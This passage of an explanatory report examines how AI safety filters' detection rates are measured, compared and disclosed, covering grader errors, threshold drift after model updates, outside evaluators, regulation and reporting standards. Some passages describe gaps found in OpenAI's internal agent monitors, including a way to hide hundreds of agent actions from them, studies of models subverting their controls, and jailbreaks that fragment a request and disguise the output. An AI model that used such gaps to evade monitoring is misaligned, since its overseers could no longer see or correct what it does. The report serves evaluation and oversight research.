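How the researchers chose the responses explains part of this. To save effort, they asked people to label only responses that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals, which any grader would get right, and left many harmless responses that one model had already misclassified. The result applies to these difficult cases, so graders would do better on the full set of responses the attacks produced.

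Even so, a grader's precision affects published attack success rates. People judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, so the first grader's precision was about 22 percent. At that precision, a reported attack success rate of 50 percent would mean a true rate of about 11 percent, not counting any successes the grader missed. In one comparison, the attack that had ranked as most successful ranked as least successful after the researchers corrected for precision. A filter tested with such a grader would look worse than it was, because harmless answers would count as successful attacks.

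Using several graders reduces some errors but not those they share. Wu and colleagues labelled TRACE by a majority vote of three models, and people intervened only when no model in the majority had quoted a verifiable passage to support its verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders agreed almost unanimously on some types of request but were consistently wrong.

Grading accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were better at recognizing explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A filter's measured recall could therefore be fairly accurate for violence but badly wrong for financial advice.

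### Fixed thresholds after a model update

A test with good items and correct labels can still go out of date. The risk is especially high for filters that use a probe, because updating the model changes the internal activity that the probe reads. An unchanged probe can then give the same prompt a different score.

Shire and Kim (November 2026) measured the effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to recognize harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a publicly released successor, kept the probe and threshold unchanged, and remeasured the rates at which the probe flagged the same harmful and harmless prompts. They tested 18 cases covering 16 model updates.

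| Type of update | Cases | False positives at least doubled | Fell by half or more | Changed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from a base model to a version trained to follow instructions | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Mostly between versions that already follow instructions | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. For a million harmless conversations, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Recall also rose, from about 40 to 79 percent, because the update raised the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts. After a different update, scores fell, and recall dropped from 73.8 to 36.5 percent.

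The area under the ROC curve changed by no more than 0.006 in each of the 18 cases. If all scores move up together, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones as often as before, so the area stays the same even though far more prompts cross the threshold. A company that checked only the area after an update would miss this increase.

The second group of updates is closer to what a company does when it replaces one chatbot version with the next, and most of those cases changed little. However, the two groups also used different data and prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference. Shire and Kim used their own probes on open models and make no claims about commercial products. The problem doesn't apply directly to filters that read only text, because they give the same text the same score whichever model is in use, although a new model may write different answers.

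A simple partial remedy is to reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts. In all nine cases in the first group, this brought the false-positive rate back to about 1 percent. In seven of them, recall ended up close to or above its original level. In the other two, which both involved the update behind the largest rise, recall ended up lower, at about 35 percent instead of 40 in one and 63 percent instead of 71 in the other. A company would have to test harmful prompts again to learn whether its recall had dropped.

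### Scores that change under the same product name

A company can change the safeguards on an existing model without changing the model's name, so users may not notice the change as they would a new release. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026, then repeated the test on July 2 with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
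| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

These are shares of the 398 prompts that models should refuse to answer for members of the public. Grok was almost 35 percentage points ahead of Gemini in May and more than 5 points behind it in July. The researchers gave each model each prompt ten times, so changes this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

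The test measures refusals by the model and its filters together. Google's service went from producing none of Gemini's refusals to producing nearly all of them, which suggests that Google had added or activated a filter. Gemini still answered almost as many of the 144 harmless prompts as before, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more of everything.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a public tracker for these scores, which it says "change from one day to the next". LatchBio similarly found that the latest version of Grok 4.6 did much better on LatchBio's biosecurity benchmark than earlier versions under the same name. In both cases, a fixed test revealed the change, but the earlier score no longer described the product people were using.

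### The same filter on a test set and on live traffic

A company could test how well a filter's measured rate carries over to live use by running the same version at the same threshold on a public test set and on a random sample of its own traffic. People would label both sets under the same policy. No company appears to have published both results for the same filter.

A few studies come close to testing on live use. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the filter that Microsoft uses in its products on 1,250 human-labeled conversations, but annotators wrote the prompts by hand, so the prompts were not a sample of traffic. The researchers also ran a test on ToxicChat, but with a different filter. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) describes 1,500 examples derived from the workload of a real safety system. The developers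 deliberately chose a mix of 934 risky and 566 harmless examples that does not match natural traffic, and a model wrote the first draft of the labels.

The comparison is practical for common harms. If 1 percent of conversations break a rule against harassment, a random sample of 20,000 is enough to measure a recall of 90 percent to within about 4 percentage points. At two minutes per conversation, one person could label the sample in about four months of full-time work. A model could label the sample first, but if it mislabelled 0.1 percent of the harmless conversations as violations, a perfect filter would appear to have a recall of 91 percent until people corrected those labels.

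Requests for help with biological weapons are too rare for this method, but comparing the results for harassment would give some indirect evidence of how well the filter catches them. If the filter caught 95 percent of harassment on the public set but only 70 percent in live traffic, the company's other test results would deserve less trust, including those for weapons. A close match would be less informative, because people seeking weapons have more reason to disguise their requests than people sending insults.

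## Who can check a published rate

A company can compare a filter's results on test cases and on live traffic because it has both the filter and the conversations. Buyers, regulators and the public usually have only the figure the company publishes. Some argue that an unchecked figure deserves little weight, while others argue that publishing the details needed to check it would help attackers, expose private conversations and invite lawsuits.

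### The case for outside checks

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardized safety claims that others could cleanly verify or falsify. The complaint is about the risk of losing control of AI, but it also applies to many detection rates. If a company says its filter catches "95 percent of harmful requests" without giving the denominator, almost no result could prove the claim wrong.

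These figures matter more than they used to. Developers once argued that their models lacked dangerous abilities, as Stein-Perlman (2025) explains in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. But by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their strongest models might help someone make a biological weapon, so their claims to be safe from misuse depended on safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust. DeepMind's report said almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

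Companies can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a buyer thinks a filter is equally likely to be strong or weak. If 90 percent of strong filters and 60 percent of weak ones come with a claim of 95 percent recall, the claim raises the chance that the filter is strong from 50 to only 60 percent. If outside checks reduced the share of weak filters sold with that claim to 10 percent, the claim would raise the chance to 90 percent.

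### The case for secrecy

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The security argument is very strong for lists of harmful prompts that got past a filter, since each one is a working attack until the company fixes the problem.

The case for secrecy is weaker for rates. Suppose a filter misses 1 percent of harmful requests on nine topics and 41 percent on a tenth. The average of 5 percent wouldn't help an attacker find the weak topic, but a table of rates by topic would. An attacker without the table could try three requests on each topic and would have about a 79 percent chance of getting at least one through on the weak topic. Keeping the table secret therefore helps mainly if the company bans people who make such attempts. Knowing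 the filter's threshold is little use to an attacker who can't see its scores, but it would help one who had a copy of the filter to practise on.

Privacy justifies limiting who reads conversations but not withholding a count, because the company's own reviewers can read the conversations and publish only the totals.

Liability may be the hardest objection to publishing a rate to answer. If a company handles a billion conversations a month and estimates that it misses 5 harmful ones per million, publishing that rate would mean announcing that it lets through 5,000 a month. A competitor that never looked for misses would have no rate to publish and might seem safer.

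Companies publish overall rates when they want to. Anthropic published its filters' recall on ExploitBench, and OpenAI published its image classifier's recall by racial group, even though one of the results was poor. Companies therefore have a much better case for keeping individual test items and misses secret than for withholding the rates.

### What users can measure

Anyone with an account can test for false positives, as in the 120-question probe of Fable 5, because the prompts are harmless and a block is usually visible. But users see only their own sessions, so they can't check an average over everyone's traffic, such as a fallback rate of under 5 percent of sessions.

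Recall is much harder for users to test. They need harmful prompts with reliable labels and enough expertise to judge whether an answer would help an attacker. They often can't tell whether a refusal came from the filter or the model. For some harms, including child sexual abuse images, possessing the test material is a crime in many countries.

Users who test a filter also risk losing their accounts. Measuring a recall of 95 percent to within 2 points takes about 460 independent harmful prompts, and the filter would flag about 435 of them. If each flag carried a 1 percent chance of a ban, the tester would lose about four accounts. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviewed seven major AI companies' policies on access and enforcement, and proposed changes that would let more outsiders evaluate their systems.

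A user can sometimes cast doubt on a near-perfect rate with a few examples. According to Stein-Perlman, xAI said that its models, even without filters, answered 0 percent of harmful requests by default and 1 percent with a jailbreak. Yet its model didn't refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. Stein-Perlman allows that this may have been intentional, with safeguards that were narrow but effective. If so, xAI's figures could be correct under its own labels, and a user who didn't know those labels couldn't tell whether the figures were correct.

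### What evaluators and operators can measure

A company can let a contracted evaluator send harmful prompts, use the model without its filter, and see the filter's scores. The evaluator can then measure recall at several thresholds and tell the filter's refusals from the model's. The company and the evaluator agree in advance on what the evaluator may test and publish.

Outside testing often has aims other than checking a published rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes assessments of GPT-5's ability to work autonomously, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Those tests help show how much damage a missed request could do, but they don't measure how often a filter misses one.

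Government testers have examined safeguards in more depth. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's protections against biological misuse every week, using tools not available to the public. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day, and an attack that got past its protections about half the time. That success rate is evidence of a serious weakness, but it describes only one attack.

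Only the operator, or someone it gives access to its traffic, can estimate how many harmful outputs go undetected in live use. In one recent case of outside access, Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Kaufman of Redwood Research spent three weeks in the summer of 2026 examining the monitors that watch OpenAI's own AI agents for misbehavior inside the company. They could read OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

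METR's main question was how much of OpenAI's agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR put the share at 99.2 percent for the internal version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and at roughly 75 to 94 percent, with substantial uncertainty, for stronger models reached through another internal interface. If misbehavior were spread evenly across eligible and ineligible traffic, a monitor that caught 95 percent of it in eligible traffic would catch between 71 and 89 percent of all misbehavior through that second interface.

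Testing the monitor alone could not have revealed this gap. The evaluators also found a way to hide hundreds of agent actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI staff, and the public received a short summary.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Several companies now invite evaluators to work more closely with them. The table lists the main recent arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

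| Evaluator and company | Subject | Relevance to detection rates |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Anthropic | Fable 5's safeguards before and after the July change | Direct, but the public verdict has no figures |
| METR, Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Could include filters |
| Accenture, Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Could include recall |
| METR, OpenAI | Misbehavior in a large training run | Looks for failures that monitors missed |
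| Apollo Research, OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers | Asks whether monitors would detect it |
| Transluce, OpenAI | Quality of the company's alignment tests | Indirect |
| Goodfire, OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Indirect |

None of these arrangements has yet given the public a figure for how often a filter catches users' harmful requests.

CAISI's testing is the most relevant example. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The US government had imposed export controls on the model less than three weeks earlier, so its testers had no obvious reason to be lenient. But Anthropic published the verdict in its own announcement, without the number of prompts, the kinds of attack or the false-positive rate. "Extraordinarily strong"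 could describe a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks or one that stops 99.99 percent, although the first lets through a hundred times as many.

Anthropic also promised to let government partners test future models' safeguards before broad release, and to let them test new safeguards it builds after serious jailbreaks. Officials may therefore see figures that buyers can't.

METR has broader access at Anthropic. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

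These terms are better for readers than earlier ones. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR could disclose a company's private information only with that company's approval. Both reports concern risks from AI systems used inside the companies, so neither checks a customer-facing filter.

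Even when an evaluator has good access, everyone else may have to take its findings on trust. In late November, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in a METR report on AI's role in speeding up the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report, saying the missing information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

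Accenture's work may be more relevant to filters, because Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists testing safeguards among Accenture's tasks. The announcement also says that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic is paying Accenture, and Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client, although being paid doesn't make its results wrong.

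OpenAI announced its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying the initial work focuses on models during training and internal use. METR will sample records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, and look for misbehavior that existing tests and monitors may have missed. This could produce an estimate of how much misbehavior they miss, but it would cover a model's behavior in training rather than users' requests.

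Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and one question in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal for future work, separates the claim that monitors cover every internal use of a model (coverage) from the claim that they would detect a rogue agent (recall). Evaluators could test the same two claims for filters on customer traffic.

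OpenAI's assessors face considerable limits. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks and accepts no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see which questions nobody was able to investigate.

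### The Workado case

US advertising law applies to a detection rate once a company uses it to sell a product. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, took action against Workado, which sold a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing. The detection rate Workado advertised had the same form as many claims about safety filters, though its tool doesn't look for harm.

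According to the FTC, Workado advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate, but independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. Random guessing would score 50 percent if half the test texts were human-written and half AI-written. Workado had claimed over 98 percent accuracy across all types of text from AI programs, according to the Federal Register (2025) notice of the case.

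The difference seems to have come largely from the choice of texts. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that the FTC alleged Workado trained the tool only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT, despite advertising a wider range that included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. A tool trained that way could do well on academic writing but be nearly useless to an ordinary customer.

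Even the 53 percent is ambiguous in the published summaries. In its announcement, the FTC describes it as accuracy on general-purpose content, which suggests a mix of human and AI writing. Inside Global Tech reports that the tool was right about half the time on AI-generated content outside academia. If every text in the test was AI-written, the figure is recall and doesn't measure false positives.

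The FTC proposed its order in April 2025 and then took public comments. It made the order final on August 28, according to FKKS's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The FTC says Workado must stop advertising the tool's accuracy unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" that the tool is as accurate as claimed. Because Workado settled, no court decided how closely a test must match a product's advertised use.

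The order is a useful warning to vendors, but it does little to help a buyer check a figure. It requires Workado to have evidence for its claims, but not to publish that evidence, and it applies only if the company makes a claim. A regulator can test a claim of 98 percent much more easily than a claim of "industry-leading protection", so enforcement against false numbers could encourage some companies to publish none.

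### European reporting duties

Under Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, online services that use automated tools to moderate content must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error in their regular transparency reports. Small businesses are exempt. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. That breakdown can reveal weaknesses that an average would hide, like the one Chu and colleagues found in Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese prompts.

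The act doesn't say which errors a platform has to measure. Meta, for example, has reported how often it reverses removals made by its automated systems. That rate depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 200 of them by mistake, and a tenth of the users affected by mistakes win an appeal. The platform restores 20 posts and can report an error rate of 2 percent, although 20 percent of the removals were wrong. The reversal rate also leaves out harmful posts that nobody found, as Meta's proactive rate does, so a platform could publish an error rate for every EU language without giving any information about recall.

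The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, deals more directly with model developers. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, calls for safeguards, such as filtering inputs and outputs, that withstand deliberate attacks like jailbreaks. Developers who follow the chapter must describe their safeguards and the limitations of those safeguards in a report to the EU's AI Office, and in many cases bring in independent evaluators.

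The code sets no minimum recall or maximum false-positive rate. It addresses the dispute over disclosure by giving regulators more information than the public. Developers publish a summary where it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The AI Office could use the full reports to compare companies, but only if the companies measured the same things.

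### Sealed test sets

A third party can avoid much of the dispute by writing its own test cases and keeping them private. It runs them on several products using the same procedure and publishes the scores. Attackers don't get the prompts, developers can't train on them, and nobody has to read users' conversations. Gray Swan's tracker of chemical-weapons jailbreaks works this way, and Trajectory Labs kept its prompt-injection scenarios from Anthropic.

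Testing a commercial product usually means sending the prompts to the company that makes it. The company could store them and train its next filter on them. It could also recognize the tester's account and apply a stricter threshold to it than to ordinary customers' accounts. A contract can forbid both, and the tester can write new prompts for each round or use anonymous accounts, though accounts that send hundreds of harmful prompts are likely to get banned.

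A company can also gain an advantage from scores alone, by submitting many versions of a filter and picking the one that scores best. Suppose it submits 20 versions to a sealed test of 400 prompts, and each version has a true recall of 90 percent. The standard error of each score is 1.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 92.8 percent on average, by luck. Because all the versions are tested on the same prompts, their errors would be similar, and the advantage would be smaller. The tester can reduce it further by limiting how often a company may submit and by publishing every score.

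Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the labels. To partly fix this, the tester could publish a random 100 of its 1,000 items after the test. If experts found no wrong labels among them, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of all the labels were wrong. The tester would have to replace the published items. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full set before testing, so that anyone who later saw the set could confirm that the tester had not changed it.

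Attackers also have reason to steal a private test set. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for publicly available models and used it to run up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. An organization that held the best jailbreaks for every major model would be a more attractive target than METR.

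Sealed tests can't measure how many harmful outputs go uncaught in live traffic, because the tester chooses the cases. For common harms, an evaluator working inside a company could check this without taking any conversations off the company's computers. The evaluator would pick a random sample of unflagged traffic, have the company's reviewers label it, relabel part of it and publish only the counts. An arrangement like METR's at Anthropic could allow this, because a count of misses doesn't have to reveal any customer's data.

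## What a comparable report would have to state

Outside evaluators can make a detection rate more trustworthy, but readers can compare two rates only if both reports give the same details. AI companies mostly choose which details to report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three unusually detailed safety reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each included useful details that the other two left out.

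STREAM initially covers tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. A report of a filter's detection rate would have to state other details, such as the threshold and the false-positive rate.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes part of a standard for safeguards. According to the report, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare across models, or how they should strengthen as models become more capable. It makes seven recommendations under four principles.

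| Principle | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Comparability across companies | 1. Report performance on shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and false-positive rates on harmless prompts. 2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do. |
| Accounting for the deployment environment | 3. Report on each major deployment configuration, rather than once per model. |
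| Treating safeguards as dynamic | 4. Specify how safeguard requirements strengthen as a model gives more help with biology, even within one capability tier. 5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings. |
| Preserving legitimate scientific use | 6. Set up trusted-access programs for vetted researchers. 7. Add other oversight if those programs relax the restrictions on the model. |

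One candidate for a shared benchmark is BioTIER, which SecureBio presents as a way to weigh safety against usefulness.

The second recommendation is to report how well the model performs after a bypass, because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with two attacks that split a request into fragments and disguised the output. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly without an attack, and 32.3 and 49 percent under the two attacks. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The first attack left the model with about 15 percent of its advantage over guessing, and the second left it with about half. A report that counted both as successful jailbreaks would hide a large difference in what an attacker gains.

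Reporting by configuration could reveal a platform with no filter, which would barely lower a company-wide recall figure if it carried little traffic.

Safeguards can change so quickly that a report written at launch soon goes out of date. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters twice within nine weeks of the model's release.

The last two recommendations concern access, but they also affect the figures. The right label can depend on who is asking, so a company with a trusted-access program needs to report separate error rates for that program.

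GovAI acknowledges that today's evaluations mostly cover safeguards on the model itself and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines a preliminary framework for evaluating all of these together, and sketches how the results could be combined into "safeguard levels" that indicate which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. These levels would be convenient for regulators, but like other combined scores, they could hide a weak safeguard unless companies also published the separate results.

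### Model cards for child-safety tools

*Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, April 2026) makes a similar proposal. It calls on developers to publish model cards for tools that detect abuse images, grooming and self-harm. These tools had almost no standardized documentation, although model cards, which Mitchell and other researchers proposed in 2019, have become normal for other kinds of AI.

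François and colleagues attribute this partly to the market. Fewer than five companies sell classifiers for new abuse images, and customers find it hard to switch. A safety engineer choosing between these classifiers often can't learn how they work. Some developers train a classifier on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids handling illegal material but can miss abuse when the child's face isn't visible. The two kinds could have the same average recall but miss different children.

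The cards that François and colleagues propose would give separate results for photographs and AI-generated images, and error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region. A company that knew its classifier did badly on one kind of image could send more of those images to human reviewers. Without this information, according to François and colleagues, organizations set thresholds wrongly or give up on the tools.

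False positives need the same breakdown. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three widely used filters for sexual and other unsuitable images and found that they wrongly flagged images of women more often than images of men, even when the images showed everyday activities. Recall by gender would not have revealed this, because recall leaves out harmless images.

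François and colleagues also describe a "tragedy of first movers", in which no company wants to publish imperfect results before its competitors do. OpenAI went first seven months later, with the card for its image classifier. ROOST is trying to make missing information easier to notice. Its free review software, Coop, has a model card for every outside classifier it includes, even if the fields are empty. ROOST and several of the researchers who praised OpenAI's card had campaigned for such cards, so their approval mainly shows that the card met their request and doesn't show that the classifier is good.

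### What a small vendor can publish

Small vendors may object that they can't afford this much testing. ROOST raises a related concern that if regulations tighten but tools don't improve, only established companies may be able to comply.

Two cards for small text classifiers on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, suggest that most of the fields are practical to report. *ncii guard v02* describes a filter for prompts that ask for intimate images of people without their consent. According to the card, the test had only 70 harmful prompts, so each one changes recall by 1.4 percentage points, and the filter misses about one harmful prompt in six overall and half of the harmful prompts in its weakest category. If the filter caught 58 of the 70, or 83 percent, the 95 percent interval for its recall is about 72 to 90 percent. A large company that published "83 percent" without the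 count would give readers less information.

The card also reports that about one in twenty flagged prompts is a false positive. That share would be much higher if most traffic were harmless.

*Qwen3 CSAM Guard 0.6b v1*, a model card for a filter that screens text prompts for child sexual abuse material, suggests a threshold for each version of the filter and gives the recall, precision, and counts of true and false positives and negatives at that threshold. The test has 4,633 prompts in 16 languages and 28 subcategories. That averages only about ten prompts for each combination of language and subcategory, too few to find a weakness in one of them. The test prompts were held out from a collection that AI models wrote for the project, so the filter may do worse on prompts that people write.

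Stating the unit, threshold, test size and version takes almost no effort. Expert labels and red-teaming are expensive, and a vendor that only supplies a classifier can't sample its customers' traffic for misses. A standard could require those four fields from everyone and the rest only from companies with many users or models that could enable severe harm. Small vendors could then write "not measured" in the other fields, and their reports would still be more useful than a percentage with no explanation.

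### Tests that become targets

Shared benchmarks create another problem, because developers have a reason to train for them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the public benchmarks most common in developers' reports had all quickly become saturated, with models scoring near the top, including on those meant to capture practical laboratory skills. Epoch AI was unsure what the high scores implied about real danger. Those benchmarks measure a model's abilities, and a benchmark for filters could saturate even faster because a developer can train a filter directly on the published prompts.

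High scores can mean that the test is too easy or that the filters have learned its items. If every filter catches 99 percent of both old and newly written prompts, the benchmark needs harder prompts. If a filter catches 99 percent of the published prompts but 85 percent of new ones, it has probably learned the published ones. A benchmark's maintainers can detect this by keeping a random half of its items private and reporting a score for each half. With 500 harmful items in each half and a filter that catches about 95 percent of them, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points.

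François and colleagues suggest testing classifiers for abuse images on closed servers. A trusted organization such as NCMEC would hold a set of verified images, and developers would submit their classifiers to it. The server would return results by type of content and demographic group. Developers would never see the images, and no one outside the organization would have to possess illegal material.

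Closed servers suit classifiers that can run on their own. They are less practical for filters that read a large model's internal activity, because the developer would have to hand over the model too. To test those filters, testers would have to keep writing new prompts.

### Medicine's STARD checklist

Medical researchers have a longer record with reporting standards. In 2003, a group of them published STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies), a checklist of 25 items for studies that measure how well a test detects a disease. The 2015 revision has 30 items. Among other things, it asks authors to state:

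- how they chose the patients
- what reference standard decided who had the disease, and why they used it
- what cut-off counted as a positive result, and whether they had chosen it in advance
- whether the people applying the reference standard knew the test result
- how many patients fell into each of the four outcomes
- how precise the estimates are, for example with 95 percent confidence intervals

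Most of these apply directly to filters. For instance, a grader who can see that the filter flagged an answer may be more inclined to call it harmful, which would inflate the filter's precision. Choosing a setting after seeing the results is also a problem in both fields. When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers, they chose each pair's weights to minimize successful attacks on the test set, so the combined scores may be slightly too good. They disclosed this and reported that equal weights worked almost as well for their best pair, which suggests that the effect there was small.

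STARD seems to have improved reporting, but slowly. *Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Korevaar et al., 2015) counted how many of the original 25 STARD items appeared in studies from 12 leading medical journals and compared the result with earlier counts.

| Year of publication | Average number of items reported, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 11.9 |
| 2004 | 13.6 |
| 2012 | 15.3 |

Nine years after STARD appeared, the average study still left out almost ten of its checklist items. The comparison also has no control group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the checklist. AI companies may improve even more slowly if a standard is voluntary. Medical journals can refuse a paper that leaves out required details, but AI companies publish their own safety reports, so pressure to include those details would have to come from customers or regulators.

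STARD also suggests that one reporting format could cover different AI harms. It works for blood tests, scans and many other kinds of test because authors must state their methods but can choose which to use. AI harms vary at least as much. Grooming develops over a whole conversation, while an abuse image is a single item. François and colleagues note that a self-harm detector that flags too much can put vulnerable young people under surveillance when they are looking for support. With a common format, every developer could report what it counted and how it handled false alarms. Catching 95 percent of grooming conversations still wouldn't be comparable to catching 95 percent of abuse images, so readers should compare products only within one type of harm.

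### Eleven fields for a detection rate

The list below is a synthesis. Existing proposals cover most of its fields in some form, but none contains all eleven.

| Field | Reason for including it | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | The same test can give different percentages for attempts, sessions and accounts | STARD, in part, by asking for counts |
| Source and size of the test set | Old flags and published attacks can inflate recall, and small tests are imprecise | STARD; François and colleagues |
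| Labelling rule and grader | A filter can seem wrong because the labels are wrong or follow another policy | STARD; Anthropic, on graders |
| Threshold | One filter can have a recall of 80, 95 or 99 percent | STARD |
| Recall, with an interval and by subgroup | An average can hide a weakness, and a small difference may be chance | STARD, for intervals; GovAI, for types of risk; François and colleagues, for groups of people |
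| False-positive rate on live traffic | Harmless test cases may be much harder or easier than ordinary requests | GovAI, for harmless prompts |
| Precision over a stated range of base rates | The share of flags that are correct falls as harm becomes rarer | Ho and colleagues |
| Coverage | A filter can't catch harm in traffic that it never examines | GovAI, in part, by asking about each deployment; monika_j and Hobbhahn, for monitors |
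| Attempts allowed | Attackers can keep trying and learn from failures | GovAI, in part, by asking how easily people bypass safeguards |
| Version and date | A company can change a filter without renaming the product | GovAI, in part, by asking about updates; STARD, for dates |
| Who measured | Companies can choose which results to publish | STARD, in part, by asking about funding |

A report on a product with several filters has to define its denominator. In its safety card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator, OpenAI measures recall as a share of the images that broke its rules according to the consensus of ten judgments by a model grader. The card defines the share that each filter caught, the share that only the prompt filter caught, and the combined total. If the image filter catches 80 percent, the prompt filter catches 60 percent, and 8 percent are caught only by the prompt filter,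 the combined recall is 88 percent. A reader who knew only the first two figures and assumed that the filters make independent mistakes would calculate 92 percent.

Ten judgments from one model may all repeat the same mistake, so a report should also compare the grader's judgments with people's. Anthropic advises evaluators to calibrate graders against labels from human experts and publish how closely the two agree. It also suggests grading with a different model from the one being tested and having a person read a sample of transcripts.

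The field for attempts should include the attacker's tools as well as the number of tries. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI says that a model may finish a task with software that saves progress and retries failed actions, even if it never completes that task in a simpler setup. Likewise, an automated attacker that can save its progress and retry is stronger than a person who has to start again after every block.

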